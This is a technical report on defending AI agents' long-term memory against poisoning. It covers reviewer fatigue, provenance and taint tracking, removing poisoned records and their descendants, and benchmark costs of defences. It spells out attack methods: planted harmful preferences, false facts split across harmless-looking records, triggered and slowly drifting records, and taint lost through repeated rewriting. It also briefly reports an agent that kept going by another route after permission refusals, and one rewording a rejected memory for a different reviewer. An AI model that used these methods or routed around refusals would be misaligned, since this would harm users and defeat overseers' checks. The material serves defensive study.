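Many approval prompts give people too little information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that some products ask only whether to allow an action, while most show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A prompt to run a setup script, for example,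 looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A reviewer may also be unable to tell from a memory's text what effect it will have. Someone who saw only "prefers brief answers" would have little reason to object. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested stored preferences that looked harmless but made assistants leave out critical information, such as warnings about health or money. When a web page planted such a preference, two of the five models saved it every time and then left critical items out of most later answers. In another test, two models chose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80–95% of answers after a planted preference, and in none when the memory was neutral.

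An evaluation prompt in *SAFE-Mem* (2026) gives a useful standard, which is to judge a memory by its effect on a future agent and not by its grammar. A fact, a preference or a detail that makes someone seem trustworthy can do as much harm as a command. For the Birch fix, the review screen could show:

| Item | What the reviewer sees | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The full record in its final wording | Approving a summary that differs from what the gateway stores |
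| Source | The failed and successful builds in the log, with any outside text marked | Treating a web page's claim as a test result |
| Scope | "Birch only", with the people and agents that this includes | Sharing the fix with Alder by accident |
| Conflicts | Records that recommend another version, including recently rejected ones | Leaving contradictory advice in memory |
| Possible influence | How the agent answers a typical build request with and without the record | Approving a harmless-looking line that changes something important |

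The last row needs a calculation. Gao and colleagues measure a memory's influence by removing it and running the same request again:

influence(m) = d(f(q, M), f(q, M without m))

Here q is the request, M is the set of retrieved memories including m, f gives the model's response, and d measures how much two responses differ. Gao and colleagues use this comparison to analyse attacks, but a gateway could run it on a few typical requests and show the reviewer any answer that changed. This roughly doubles the compute needed for each test request. It also misses a memory that affects responses only when a particular trigger is present, unless one of the test requests contains that trigger.

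The review screen should show rejected candidates because an agent may try again. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent found another way to continue. An agent could similarly reword a rejected memory and submit it to a different reviewer.

### What the work costs

The daily cost of review is:

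hours = candidates × review burden × minutes per review / 60

Suppose Birch and Alder together produce 100 candidates a day and each review takes two minutes. With the review burdens that Qi and colleagues measured for GovMem and for the simpler rule that sends correlated evidence to people, the cost would be:

GovMem: 100 × 0.692 × 2 / 60 ≈ 2.3 hours

simpler rule: 100 × 0.492 × 2 / 60 ≈ 1.6 hours

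The simpler rule saves about 40 minutes a day, assuming each review takes two minutes. That is enough time to read a record and glance at its source, but not to rerun a build. If each review took ten minutes, GovMem's queue would need 11.5 hours a day, more than one full-time reviewer could cover. Reviewers would then be tempted to approve records without checking them.

### Whether reviewers catch bad writes

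There appears to be no published controlled test of whether human approval stops memory poisoning. The closest evidence is about people approving commands or reviewing code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless.

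In a more worrying controlled experiment from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. By comparison, GovMem's queue would give a single reviewer about 69 candidates a day.

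Auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, and doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

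It isn't clear whether people would review memory writes better or worse than permission prompts. A reviewer can work through a queue between tasks and look things up, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who wants to carry on. But a false version number in a memory looks like a true one, while a dangerous command is visible in the prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

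Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

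Yu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that experience made reviewers careless, because the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most, which fits declining attention better than growing confidence alone. Even so, an approval rate of 37% is far below 97%. People seem to look more carefully at a finished piece of work than at a request to run one command, and a curated record is probably somewhere in between.

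Munirathinam plans to study memorywire's review screen with 10 to 20 operators. The study would mainly test whether the screen makes review faster than approving everything blindly. This is an odd comparison because blind approval takes almost no time. Speed also wouldn't show whether the operators had caught a poisoned record.

### Writes that look harmless one at a time

Even a careful reviewer can approve a series of records that together cause harm. Gao and colleagues give an example of three statements made on different occasions. The first is that the team has two deployment environments, the second is that the new one responds faster, and the third gives the new environment's address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent that retrieves all three may deploy the team's code there.

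A reviewer has a reasonable chance of stopping this attack because the third statement introduces an unfamiliar address. Faizan's rules would add points for the address even if it looked respectable. The preview of possible influence could also help, as long as it includes the records already in memory, because the address might change nothing on its own but could change where the agent deploys when combined with the other two statements.

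Slow drift is harder to stop because no single record has to contain anything suspicious. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that hides a few poisoned records among many good ones. The agent imitates the past work it retrieves, so it gradually starts to skip validation or reuse outdated results. For Birch, a poisoned record might describe a build that passed without the usual checksum test. One such record could be accurate and useful, but after retrieving several, the agent would treat the test as optional.

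To catch this, someone has to review a topic as a whole from time to time, for example by reading every record about Birch's package downloads once a month. Gao and colleagues' measure for pairs of memories could help to choose which records to read together:

interaction(i, j) = influence(i) + influence(j) − joint influence(i, j)

The joint influence of two memories is how much the response changes when both are missing. Suppose a harmful answer needs both memories, and losing that answer counts as a change of 1. Removing either memory alone changes the response by 1, and so does removing both. Adding the two individual changes and subtracting the joint influence gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a positive result means that the memories work together. The number of pairs to test grows quickly, with 20 records making 190 pairs, so the test suits an occasional audit of one topic better than a check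 on every write.

### Making review manageable

The firm can save its reviewers' attention for the records that need it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that adjusting the level of checking to the risk was the only approach that claimed both low fatigue and high security, but that no product had adopted it. Anthropic's auto mode now does something close to this for commands. For Birch's memory, the tiers might be:

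| Candidate | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A coding convention that the gateway can confirm in Birch's repository | Nobody in advance, but the contributor can delete it later |
| A fix from one session | A Birch maintainer |
| A package server, security setting, payment detail or new contact | The person responsible for it, after checking a source other than the session |
| A general preference, such as brief answers | The user it applies to, after seeing how it changes answers on important topics |
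| Any record that will leave Birch | A Birch maintainer and a second reviewer |

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, similarly uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams.

Some candidates needn't reach the queue. *What should AI forget?* (2026) describes Fence, a system that keeps conversations out of memory when they fall into sensitive categories chosen by the user. Fence was designed to protect privacy, not to stop poisoning, but the firm could use the same kind of standing rule for passwords or client contracts.

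Batching can make the remaining decisions more meaningful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those users probably wanted a different plan and hadn't spotted a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. The gateway could present all the candidates about Birch's package downloads together, which would also make related fragments easier to notice. Each record should still need its own decision, because a single "approve all" button would let one bad record through with 19 good ones.

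The gateway should reject candidates that nobody reviews within a set time, perhaps two weeks. If it approved them instead, an attacker could get a malicious candidate approved just by waiting. The raw trace would remain in the log, so a curator could propose a useful lesson again. An attacker might also flood the queue so that good candidates expire unread, which is a reason to limit how many can come from one source.

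A second reviewer makes sense for shared records, but repeating the same check adds less than it might seem to. If two people each caught 13.6% of bad records, and their mistakes were independent, the share that at least one of them caught would be:

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

If both reviewers were tired and each caught only 5%, together they would catch about 10%. The real figures could be lower, because text that convinces one person may well convince another. Giving the reviewers different questions would be better. Before the Birch fix went to Alder, a Birch maintainer could check that it revealed nothing confidential, and someone from the security team could check that it was safe to follow. Each should decide without seeing the other's answer, and the record should stay private if they disagree. Each also needs a separate login, which memorywire's shared access token doesn't provide.

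Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals from one person, and showing reviewers how their approval rates change over time, but they haven't tested these remedies. The firm could test them by adding known false records to the queue, much as Anthropic replaced ordinary prompts with dangerous ones. The gateway would have to keep the test records out of memory even if a reviewer approved them. After a few weeks, the firm would know roughly what share of false records its reviewers catch, and whether that share falls as the queue gets longer.

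## Provenance, checks at the moment of use, and undoing a bad write

A gateway will let some bad records through, because reviewers miss some and attackers can write false statements that survive curation. The gateway can still limit the damage if it checks a record's origin just before the agent acts on it, and if the firm can completely remove a bad record once someone finds it.

Checking a memory at the moment of use and undoing a bad write both depend on the memory's derivation, meaning the records and outside texts that went into it. Taint is a mark of untrusted origin that passes from a record or text to anything derived from it. If a web page is tainted, so is a summary that draws on it, and so is a skill that draws on the summary. If the mark did not carry over, summarizing the page would hide the text's origin, because the firm's own agent wrote the summary.

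### How MemLineage tracks ancestry

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe a memory store that combines signatures with a record of each memory's parents. It works in five steps:

1. The system gives each new record a trust label: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted records, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external material such as a web page.
2. It lists the record's parents, which by default are the texts the agent retrieved just before writing. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new record.
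3. The writer's private key signs the text, label and parents together. Anyone who later changes the label invalidates the signature.
4. When a search returns the record, the system checks the signature, drops the record if the check fails, and otherwise shows the label beside the text.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as running code or sending money, a gate looks up the labels of the memories behind the action's details.

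A derived record takes the worst label among the parents that influenced it enough:

label(c) = highest label(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new record, p is a parent, w is the parent's weight and τ is a threshold. The simplest setting gives every retrieved parent a weight of 1. Another uses a language model to estimate the weights. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the record gets label 0, so the system treats it as trusted.

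Suppose the web page from the Birch session stated that the project's packages now come from a new server, and the agent's summary of the session repeated this:

| Event | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the web page | 3 | The page counts as external |
| The agent writes and signs a summary, with the page as a parent | 3, inherited | The summary enters Birch's memory |
| Three weeks later, another Birch session retrieves the summary | 3 | The label appears beside the text |
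| The agent proposes to install a package from the new server | 3 | The gate traces the address to external text and refuses |

Checking signatures alone would allow the installation, because Birch's agent did write the summary. The ancestry check stops it at the last step, if the firm has listed package installation as a sensitive action. Until then, the agent can read the summary and use the rest of it.

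The gate can also ask the user, or remove the tainted record from the prompt and let the agent try again. If a trusted source has a value for the same detail, the gate can use that value instead. For Birch, it could replace the new server's address with the one in the approved build settings.

### What Ouyang and Hou measured

The main test of MemLineage used a scripted agent and three kinds of attack. With no defence, all three succeeded. Signatures stopped the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the record, and MemLineage stopped all three. The script behaves identically every time, so these results confirm that the rules work as written but don't show how often real attacks would fail.

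Ouyang and Hou also compared MemLineage with two coarser schemes. One stops the agent from recalling any memory, and the other blocks sensitive actions whenever anything untrusted is in the context:

| Scheme | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Mixed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | not reported |
| No recall | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | not reported |
| Whole context restricted | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
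| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

The mixed tasks combine trusted and untrusted material, such as a genuine bill and a stranger's note about where to send the payment. Restricting the whole context blocks the payment even when every detail comes from the bill. MemLineage checks each detail separately, so it could allow the payment or restore the right recipient. It let none of the attacker's values through.

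The comparison favours MemLineage in two ways. Ouyang and Hou modelled the coarser schemes themselves, and the published systems these stand in for, Memory Sandbox and RTW-A, might do better. They also built the mixed tasks around the distinction MemLineage draws. The results still illustrate the drawback of a coarse rule, since a coding agent's context nearly always contains something from outside.

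The tests of MemLineage with live models were small. An agent summarised an external document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it, though the 95% intervals for the rate extend to 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.2 never took the action under any condition.

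The gate also worked on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Ouyang and Hou deliberately made the agent trust instructions in tool outputs, and the attack succeeded in all six cases without MemLineage and in none with it. The agent completed the user's own task in two cases when the gate only refused, and in four when it substituted trusted values. Those values came from the benchmark's answers, so a firm would need its own reliable source. AgentDojo has no long-term memory, so these cases tested the gate but not the ancestry records.

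### How taint gets lost

The system relies on each record's list of parents and their weights. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the agent wrote a record without declaring the web text behind it, and the attack succeeded. In another, the list included the untrusted parent, but its weight of 0.2 was below the threshold of 0.3, so the system ignored it and allowed the action.

Repeated rewriting can have the same effect. Suppose a model's estimate of a parent's influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite:

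w_k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

The weight is 0.44 at the third rewrite and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth version of the Birch sentence would lose its taint and count as trusted. Raising the threshold weakens the protection because more parents fall below it.

Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests. One sets the threshold to zero, so any recorded untrusted influence counts. Another refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder to send an email, because a user's direct note has no parent. For package installations, the protection is probably worth an occasional request for confirmation.

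The gate doesn't cover the agent's answers. If a developer asked where Birch's packages come from, the agent could give the false address, and the developer might use it. The gate would also miss a poisoned memory that led the agent to skip a checksum test, because skipping a step produces no tool call to check.

### Labels for records or for whole sessions

The page was in the agent's context when it wrote the summary, so MemLineage's simplest setting would taint the working Birch fix too. A later agent could describe the fix but might not be allowed to apply it.

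Zou and colleagues designed AgentKernel to avoid labeling a whole session by its least trusted and most secret items. In their example, one session contains a user preference that is trusted and public, a private email that is trusted and secret, and a web excerpt that is untrusted and public. Labeling the whole session this way would mark every item untrusted and secret, although none is both, and would make most of the session's memories unusable.

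AgentKernel would label each record separately. It would split the session into segments by source, extract candidate memories, and identify which segments support each one. It would then look for the least restrictive label consistent with that support. The Birch fix could stay trusted because the failed and successful builds support it, but the sentence about the server would be marked as tainted because its only support is the web page.

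The difficult step is working out which segments support a memory. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, which could make a label too lenient. A session label avoids that mistake because it doesn't require dividing the session. Zou and colleagues accept the risk to keep memories usable, and they rely on separate limits on which files and network addresses a tool can reach.

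This is a design argument, not an experimental result. MemLineage's mixed tasks support the claim that coarse labels block too much, but they don't test whether software can divide a real session correctly. A firm could use record labels for most work and keep the session's worst label for a few actions, such as changing a package server, which a person would then have to confirm.

AgentKernel also marks text from memory as non-executable data. A model can still mistake marked text for a command, so Zou and colleagues go too far when they claim that the model can't interpret it as instructions. Ouyang and Hou use a similar marker to protect the model that estimates parents' weights, and they acknowledge that some risk remains. Their main tests replaced that model with scripted scores, so the tests don't show how well the marker works.

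Even a perfect marker would help only against commands, because an agent that treated the false statement about Birch's server purely as data could still believe it. A marker is more dependable when a program reads it, as MemLineage's gate does.

### Withdrawing a record and its descendants

Suppose the security team discovers the false server three weeks later. Deleting the original record would leave the summary in place, along with any skill the agent had made from it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites SkillJack, an attack that works through saved skills. According to SkillJack's abstract, 80% of these attacks persisted after the original poisoned records were deleted.

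*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-Mem, by deleting, correcting or replacing source records. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records remained available afterwards, and at least 92.4% of later actions still used invalid information. None of the six systems was designed to trace such effects.

Their own method starts from the bad record and follows the links to everything derived from it, ignoring links that only mean two records are similar. It withdraws the whole set before repairing anything, so no agent can use a bad record in the meantime. A version that left the records available during repair took about half as long but exposed all of them.

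The next step is to decide which withdrawn records are worth rebuilding from valid sources. The method chooses the set with the highest total of:

value of the rebuilt record − λ × cost of rebuilding it

λ sets how much cost matters. A record can be in the set only if every repaired record it depends on is there too, and a standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly. For Birch, the method might first rebuild the session summary without the web page, then rebuild a skill from the new summary. Each replacement has to pass checks before agents can use it. Checking the format alone had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and testing performance alone had one of 29.8%. The full set of checks let no bad replacements through.

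Most withdrawn records were never restored. After deletions, the method restored 22.4% of the records it considered repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Trying to repair every candidate restored only 24.6% and 5.5%, and used more resources. A firm with a few thousand short records could reasonably withdraw every record derived from a deleted one and have a maintainer rewrite the useful ones.

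The method left no affected records available, but Zhao and colleagues note that this follows from the design when the links are complete. When they removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected records stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did, because one missing link can hide every record beyond it. The gateway should therefore keep a deleted record's identifier and links even after it erases the text, or nobody will be able to find the remaining descendants.

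Removing too much is also a common mistake. *MemSecBench* (2026) examined 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. Of the cases where poisoning had succeeded, 86.3% passed the test for removing the malicious content, but only 62.5% passed the one for preserving harmless memories.

Munirathinam combines both concerns in PurgeBench, a benchmark that plants 30 poisoned entries and scores the cleanup:

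score = harmonic mean(share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored zero. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because it searched for commands and leaked secrets while the poison was plausible false facts. Recorded provenance helped recovery most, although Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the memory format that records provenance.

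### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring a snapshot from before the attack works even if the links are incomplete. If the false server entered Birch's memory on 3 March, the firm could restore the 2 March snapshot, but it would lose every good record written since. Restoring a snapshot is therefore best when the provenance is too damaged to trust. When the provenance is good, withdrawing only the descendants loses less.

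Restoring a snapshot also restores old permissions. If the firm had shared the Birch fix with Alder in February and withdrawn access on 10 March, the restored store would let Alder's agents read it again. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored store to apply current deletions and access rules. The gateway should apply them before it answers any searches.

Deleting or restoring memories may still leave the agent with a wrong answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a new button on a web page. Three poisoned memories, ranging from a corrupted observation to a short final answer, led it to the wrong name. Deleting all three didn't recover the right name. The system had to replay the affected steps, which produced the correct answer and clean replacements for the memories. This is one illustrative case, but Birch could face the same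 problem if a withdrawn summary held the only note of how the build works.

### Checking that a deletion worked

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested in *AfterDeleteBench* whether a model could still reveal a secret after its source record was deleted. They stored a synthetic private code in an agent's memory, saved a summary that included the code, and deleted the original record. A matching agent went through the same process without receiving the code.

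A single direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of data. Agents that had never received the code never revealed it. The summaries were exact copies of the source text joined together, so it isn't surprising that the code survived.

In a harder version, the researchers stored the code's three parts in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. No record contained the complete code, so searching the store for the deleted text would have found nothing. Three models still reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases. When they left out one part, no model recovered the complete code, but the models revealed the remaining parts in most cases.

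Removing every recorded descendant reduced recovery to zero, again with complete provenance. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the code again did not remove the copies already in memory. The tests used small, older models and exact codes as secrets, so the percentages may not carry over to a current agent or to facts in ordinary prose.

Scoring can also hide a failed deletion. In one set-up, the scoring software was set up to read a different answer format from the one in the prompt. It recorded no recoveries for Mistral or Phi-3, although the code appeared in 77 of 104 raw replies from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3. For Birch, a tester should start a new session, ask where packages come from, request an installation, and check the reply and the proposed command for the false address. Running the same requests on a copy of memory that never held the record would show whether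 the address came from somewhere else. Lin and colleagues also recommend repeating such tests after a restore, because an old snapshot can bring back deleted information.

### When the records are wrong or the harm is done

Accurate links don't help if the original label is wrong. An import script might label a copied web page as company documentation, and every summary of it would then count as trusted. Similarly, a valid signature on a tool's output proves which tool returned the text, but not who wrote it. An issue tracker, for example, returns comments from strangers. If an attacker steals a writer's key, the check will also accept text that falsely names that writer as its author.

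A true record from a trusted source can also mislead. Several accurate notes of builds that passed without the checksum test could lead the agent to skip that test, and the ancestry check would not block them because their source is trusted.

Removing a memory also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done with it. If the agent installed a package from the false server, the firm has to find the sessions that retrieved the record, rebuild the affected machines and replace any keys the package could have read. It should check the build settings before it repairs the memory, because the agent may have written the false address there, and a curator that trusts those settings could copy the address back into memory.

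## How well the defences hold and what they cost

A gateway can check a memory when the agent proposes to save it, when a search returns it, or just before the agent acts on it. A write-time check runs once per record and can examine the record's source, but it runs before anyone knows which request will retrieve the record. A read-time check can compare the record with the current request and the other results, but it runs on every search, so it can repeat the same mistake. An action-time check examines a proposed step, such as installing a package, but not the agent's answers.

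Four measures describe how well a defence works and what it costs:

attack success = attacks that change a later answer or action / all attacks

lost task success = success rate without the defence − success rate with it, when nobody attacks

false rejection rate = harmless items blocked / harmless items checked

token overhead = tokens the defence uses / tokens the agent uses without it

Attack success here covers the whole attack, whereas the MPBench figure of the same name covered only whether the memory was planted. A low rate is not enough to judge a defence without the other three measures. For example, Gao and colleagues included a control that rejects every proposed write. It blocked every poisoned record, but agents with this control answered only 2.2% of questions correctly when the right answer depended on a legitimate update.

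### Checks on writing

Gao and colleagues' MemPoison benchmark, which is unrelated to the MemPoison attack, compares twelve defences on 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest kind, one record contains the whole false claim. In the second, the attacker splits the claim across several records that look harmless separately. In the third, a record, such as an instruction to copy month-end reports to an outside address, has no effect until a particular situation arises.

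The researchers tested ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, with three simple ways of storing memories. Each search returned three records. The table gives attack success for a selection of the defences, averaged over the models:

| Defence | Acts on | One false record | Split across records | Waits for a trigger | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
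| Contradiction check | Writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge | Writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| PromptGuard, a prompt-injection filter | Writing | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| Perplexity filter | Writing | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | Reading | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Contradiction check, novelty filter and lower ranking | Both | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

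Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time defences weaken sharply once an attack goes beyond a single false record. The contradiction check fits this well: of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, it prevented 89% of those using a single record, but only 56% of split attacks and 64% of those with a trigger. The language model judge fits less well, because it prevented 73%, 57% and 75% respectively. Triggered attacks still succeed more often than single-record attacks against the judge, mainly because they succeed more often without a defence. Split attacks are the more consistent weakness, since both defences prevented a smaller share of them than of either other type.

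The benchmark may understate the danger of split attacks. Across the write-time defences, 38.6% of these attacks got all their fragments into memory but failed because the search didn't return every fragment. When the search did return them all, the fragments influenced the answer 83.6% of the time. Many memory systems return five or ten records rather than the benchmark's three, and attacks on undefended agents succeeded more often as the search returned more records.

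The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. It did badly because ordinary technical records contain odd-looking addresses and settings, while the poisoned records were fluent prose. Single-record attacks succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it, probably because it removed correct records that would have competed with the false one.

The absolute rates may be somewhat too high. A program scored the answers by comparing their words with the expected correct and poisoned ones. In a sample checked by two people, about a quarter of the answers it counted as poisoned looked ambiguous to both of them. This should affect the absolute rates more than comparisons between defences.

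*When Agents Remember Too Much* tests a defence called AM-Sentry on an email assistant. The assistant first processes 32 emails and calendar entries from a simulated working week. It then receives an attacker's message, such as one introducing a new colleague to copy in on client emails. The researchers ran 16 such attacks, five times each, on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL) with four models. Without a defence, almost all the attacks entered memory and about 60% took effect.

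AM-Sentry has three write policies. Under the loosest, a language model decides only whether a memory will be useful. Under the middle one, the model gives four scores from 0 to 1, and the software combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact, and the origin score is 0.2 for an untrusted email. The formulas have a serious flaw, because they give every fact a vulnerability of 0, whoever sent it. For example, an untrusted email might state as a fact that Birch's packages come from a new server. Its vulnerability would be 0 × 0.8 = 0. If the model rated the fact as essential but gave it zero trust, its usefulness would be 0.6, so the policy would save it.

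With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of attacks that used polite, descriptive wording. The strictest policy scores each entry on seven criteria, rejects any with a low score for harmlessness, and has a second model look for signs that the attacker manipulated the first. On average, it admitted 15% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B.

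Its test for harmlessness may not suit a coding agent, because it gives the lowest score to any memory that could change the agent's behaviour, and the Birch fix is useful because it changes what the agent does. ExpeL, the only one of the five systems that stores worked procedures instead of facts, generally performed worse on ordinary tasks as the policies became stricter.

### Checks on reading and before an action

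The defence in Gao and colleagues' table that lowers records' ranking multiplies each record's relevance by a weight for its source, such as 0.7 for user input and 0.4 for a tool's output. This cut the success rate of split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0% but barely affected other attacks, probably because a split attack fails if one fragment drops out of the top three, whereas a single poisoned record often stays there even with a lower score.

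The search method also affects how often attacks succeed. In a further test without defences, Gao and colleagues put 500 records in Mem0. Attacks succeeded about 21% of the time when the search used embeddings alone and roughly 40% when it also matched keywords. Accuracy without an attack was also higher with embeddings alone. Keyword matching might still be useful for error messages and version numbers, which this test didn't examine separately.

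AM-Sentry can add a read-time screen to its write policy. The screen uses a language model to drop search results that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions, contradict trusted memories, or make claims from outsiders that nobody can verify. With the strictest write policy and the screen, average attack success was below 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama. With Llama, 77% of attacks were stored, but the screen doesn't account for the whole drop from 77% to 20%. Some of the stored attacks would have failed anyway, because the search missed them or the model didn't act on them.

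The combined defence of Gao and colleagues had an overall attack success rate of 10.7%, similar to AM-Sentry's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gao and colleagues mostly scored short answers, while *When Agents Remember Too Much* scored the actions of an office assistant facing different attacks. The models and memory systems also differed, and the AM-Sentry figures come from the team that built it.

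Neither study tested a check just before an action, nor did the other two benchmarks discussed below. The closest evidence is still MemLineage's small tests, in which a gate traced the details of a proposed action back to outside text. An action-time check should add little overhead if it covers only a few sensitive actions, but without a comparison on the same attacks, it is unclear whether it protects better than the earlier checks.

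### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a small cost on every task could outweigh protection against a rare attack. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this cost with no attacks at all. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Mem0 processed five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public set of chats between two people. It then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik repeated the whole process three times for each defence:

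| Defence | Acts on | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy | Token overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for eight suspicious phrases | Writing | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Source check | Writing | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Model that looks for suspicious messages | Writing | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Model that drops untrustworthy memories | Reading | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
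| All four | Both | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

The accuracy figures don't show that the defences improve answers. Accuracy on one conversation rose by 9.1 points with the source check on, even though the check blocked nothing, because the agent extracts slightly different memories each time it runs. The 95% interval for the read-time model's effect was −2.6 to +3.8 points, so the model may have had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

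The read-time model made more mistakes than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. People examined 50 of the withheld memories and found that only two gave reason for distrust. Another 26 were relevant to the question, although withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The model judged each memory without the question or the original message, which probably contributed to the errors. It also judged memories again at every search, and withheld each rejected memory 2.4 times on average.

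In this test, checking the memories for one question took about six times as many tokens as checking one incoming message. Read-time checks would use even more tokens if the agent searched memory before every step. Bhowmik didn't measure delay, but a read-time check that calls a model should add far more than the 19 milliseconds that Arceo and Narsing measured for a permission check. A write-time check can usually run in the background.

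The defences may disrupt Birch's normal work more than they disrupted the LoCoMo tests. The source check blocks anything that doesn't come from the user, but LoCoMo has no source labels, so the check could not block anything there. Nearly everything in Birch's log comes from a tool, so the same rule would reject most of it. Coding logs are also full of commands, which a model looking for attacks might mistake for hostile instructions. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

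A drop in accuracy can also easily be blamed on a defence when something else caused it. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point drop to the read-time model, but 2.9 of those points came from the defended agent answering with a different model from the undefended one.

In the MemPoison benchmark's attack-free runs, the contradiction check appears to lower accuracy by less than one point. But the agent saved only background records in those runs, and the check accepts these without examining them. The check's effect on legitimate updates, such as Birch moving to a new package server, is therefore unknown. Gao and colleagues tested legitimate updates but report the results only for the control that rejects everything.

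The MemPoison benchmark set its adjustable filters to keep 85% of harmless records, which means rejecting about one in seven. Bhowmik's write-time model rejected one message in 250. A stricter filter usually catches more attacks, so a firm can't expect the protection in the MemPoison benchmark with the low rejection rate in *The Price of Safety*.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* measures both protection and usefulness. Its tasks include legitimate changes, such as an extended deadline. For A-Mem, a score for how closely answers matched the expected text fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging, but the test covers one invented week, and the paper doesn't report the extra tokens or time. The strictest policy with the read-time screen needs up to two model calls for each write and at least one for each search.

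### Poison that builds up over many tasks

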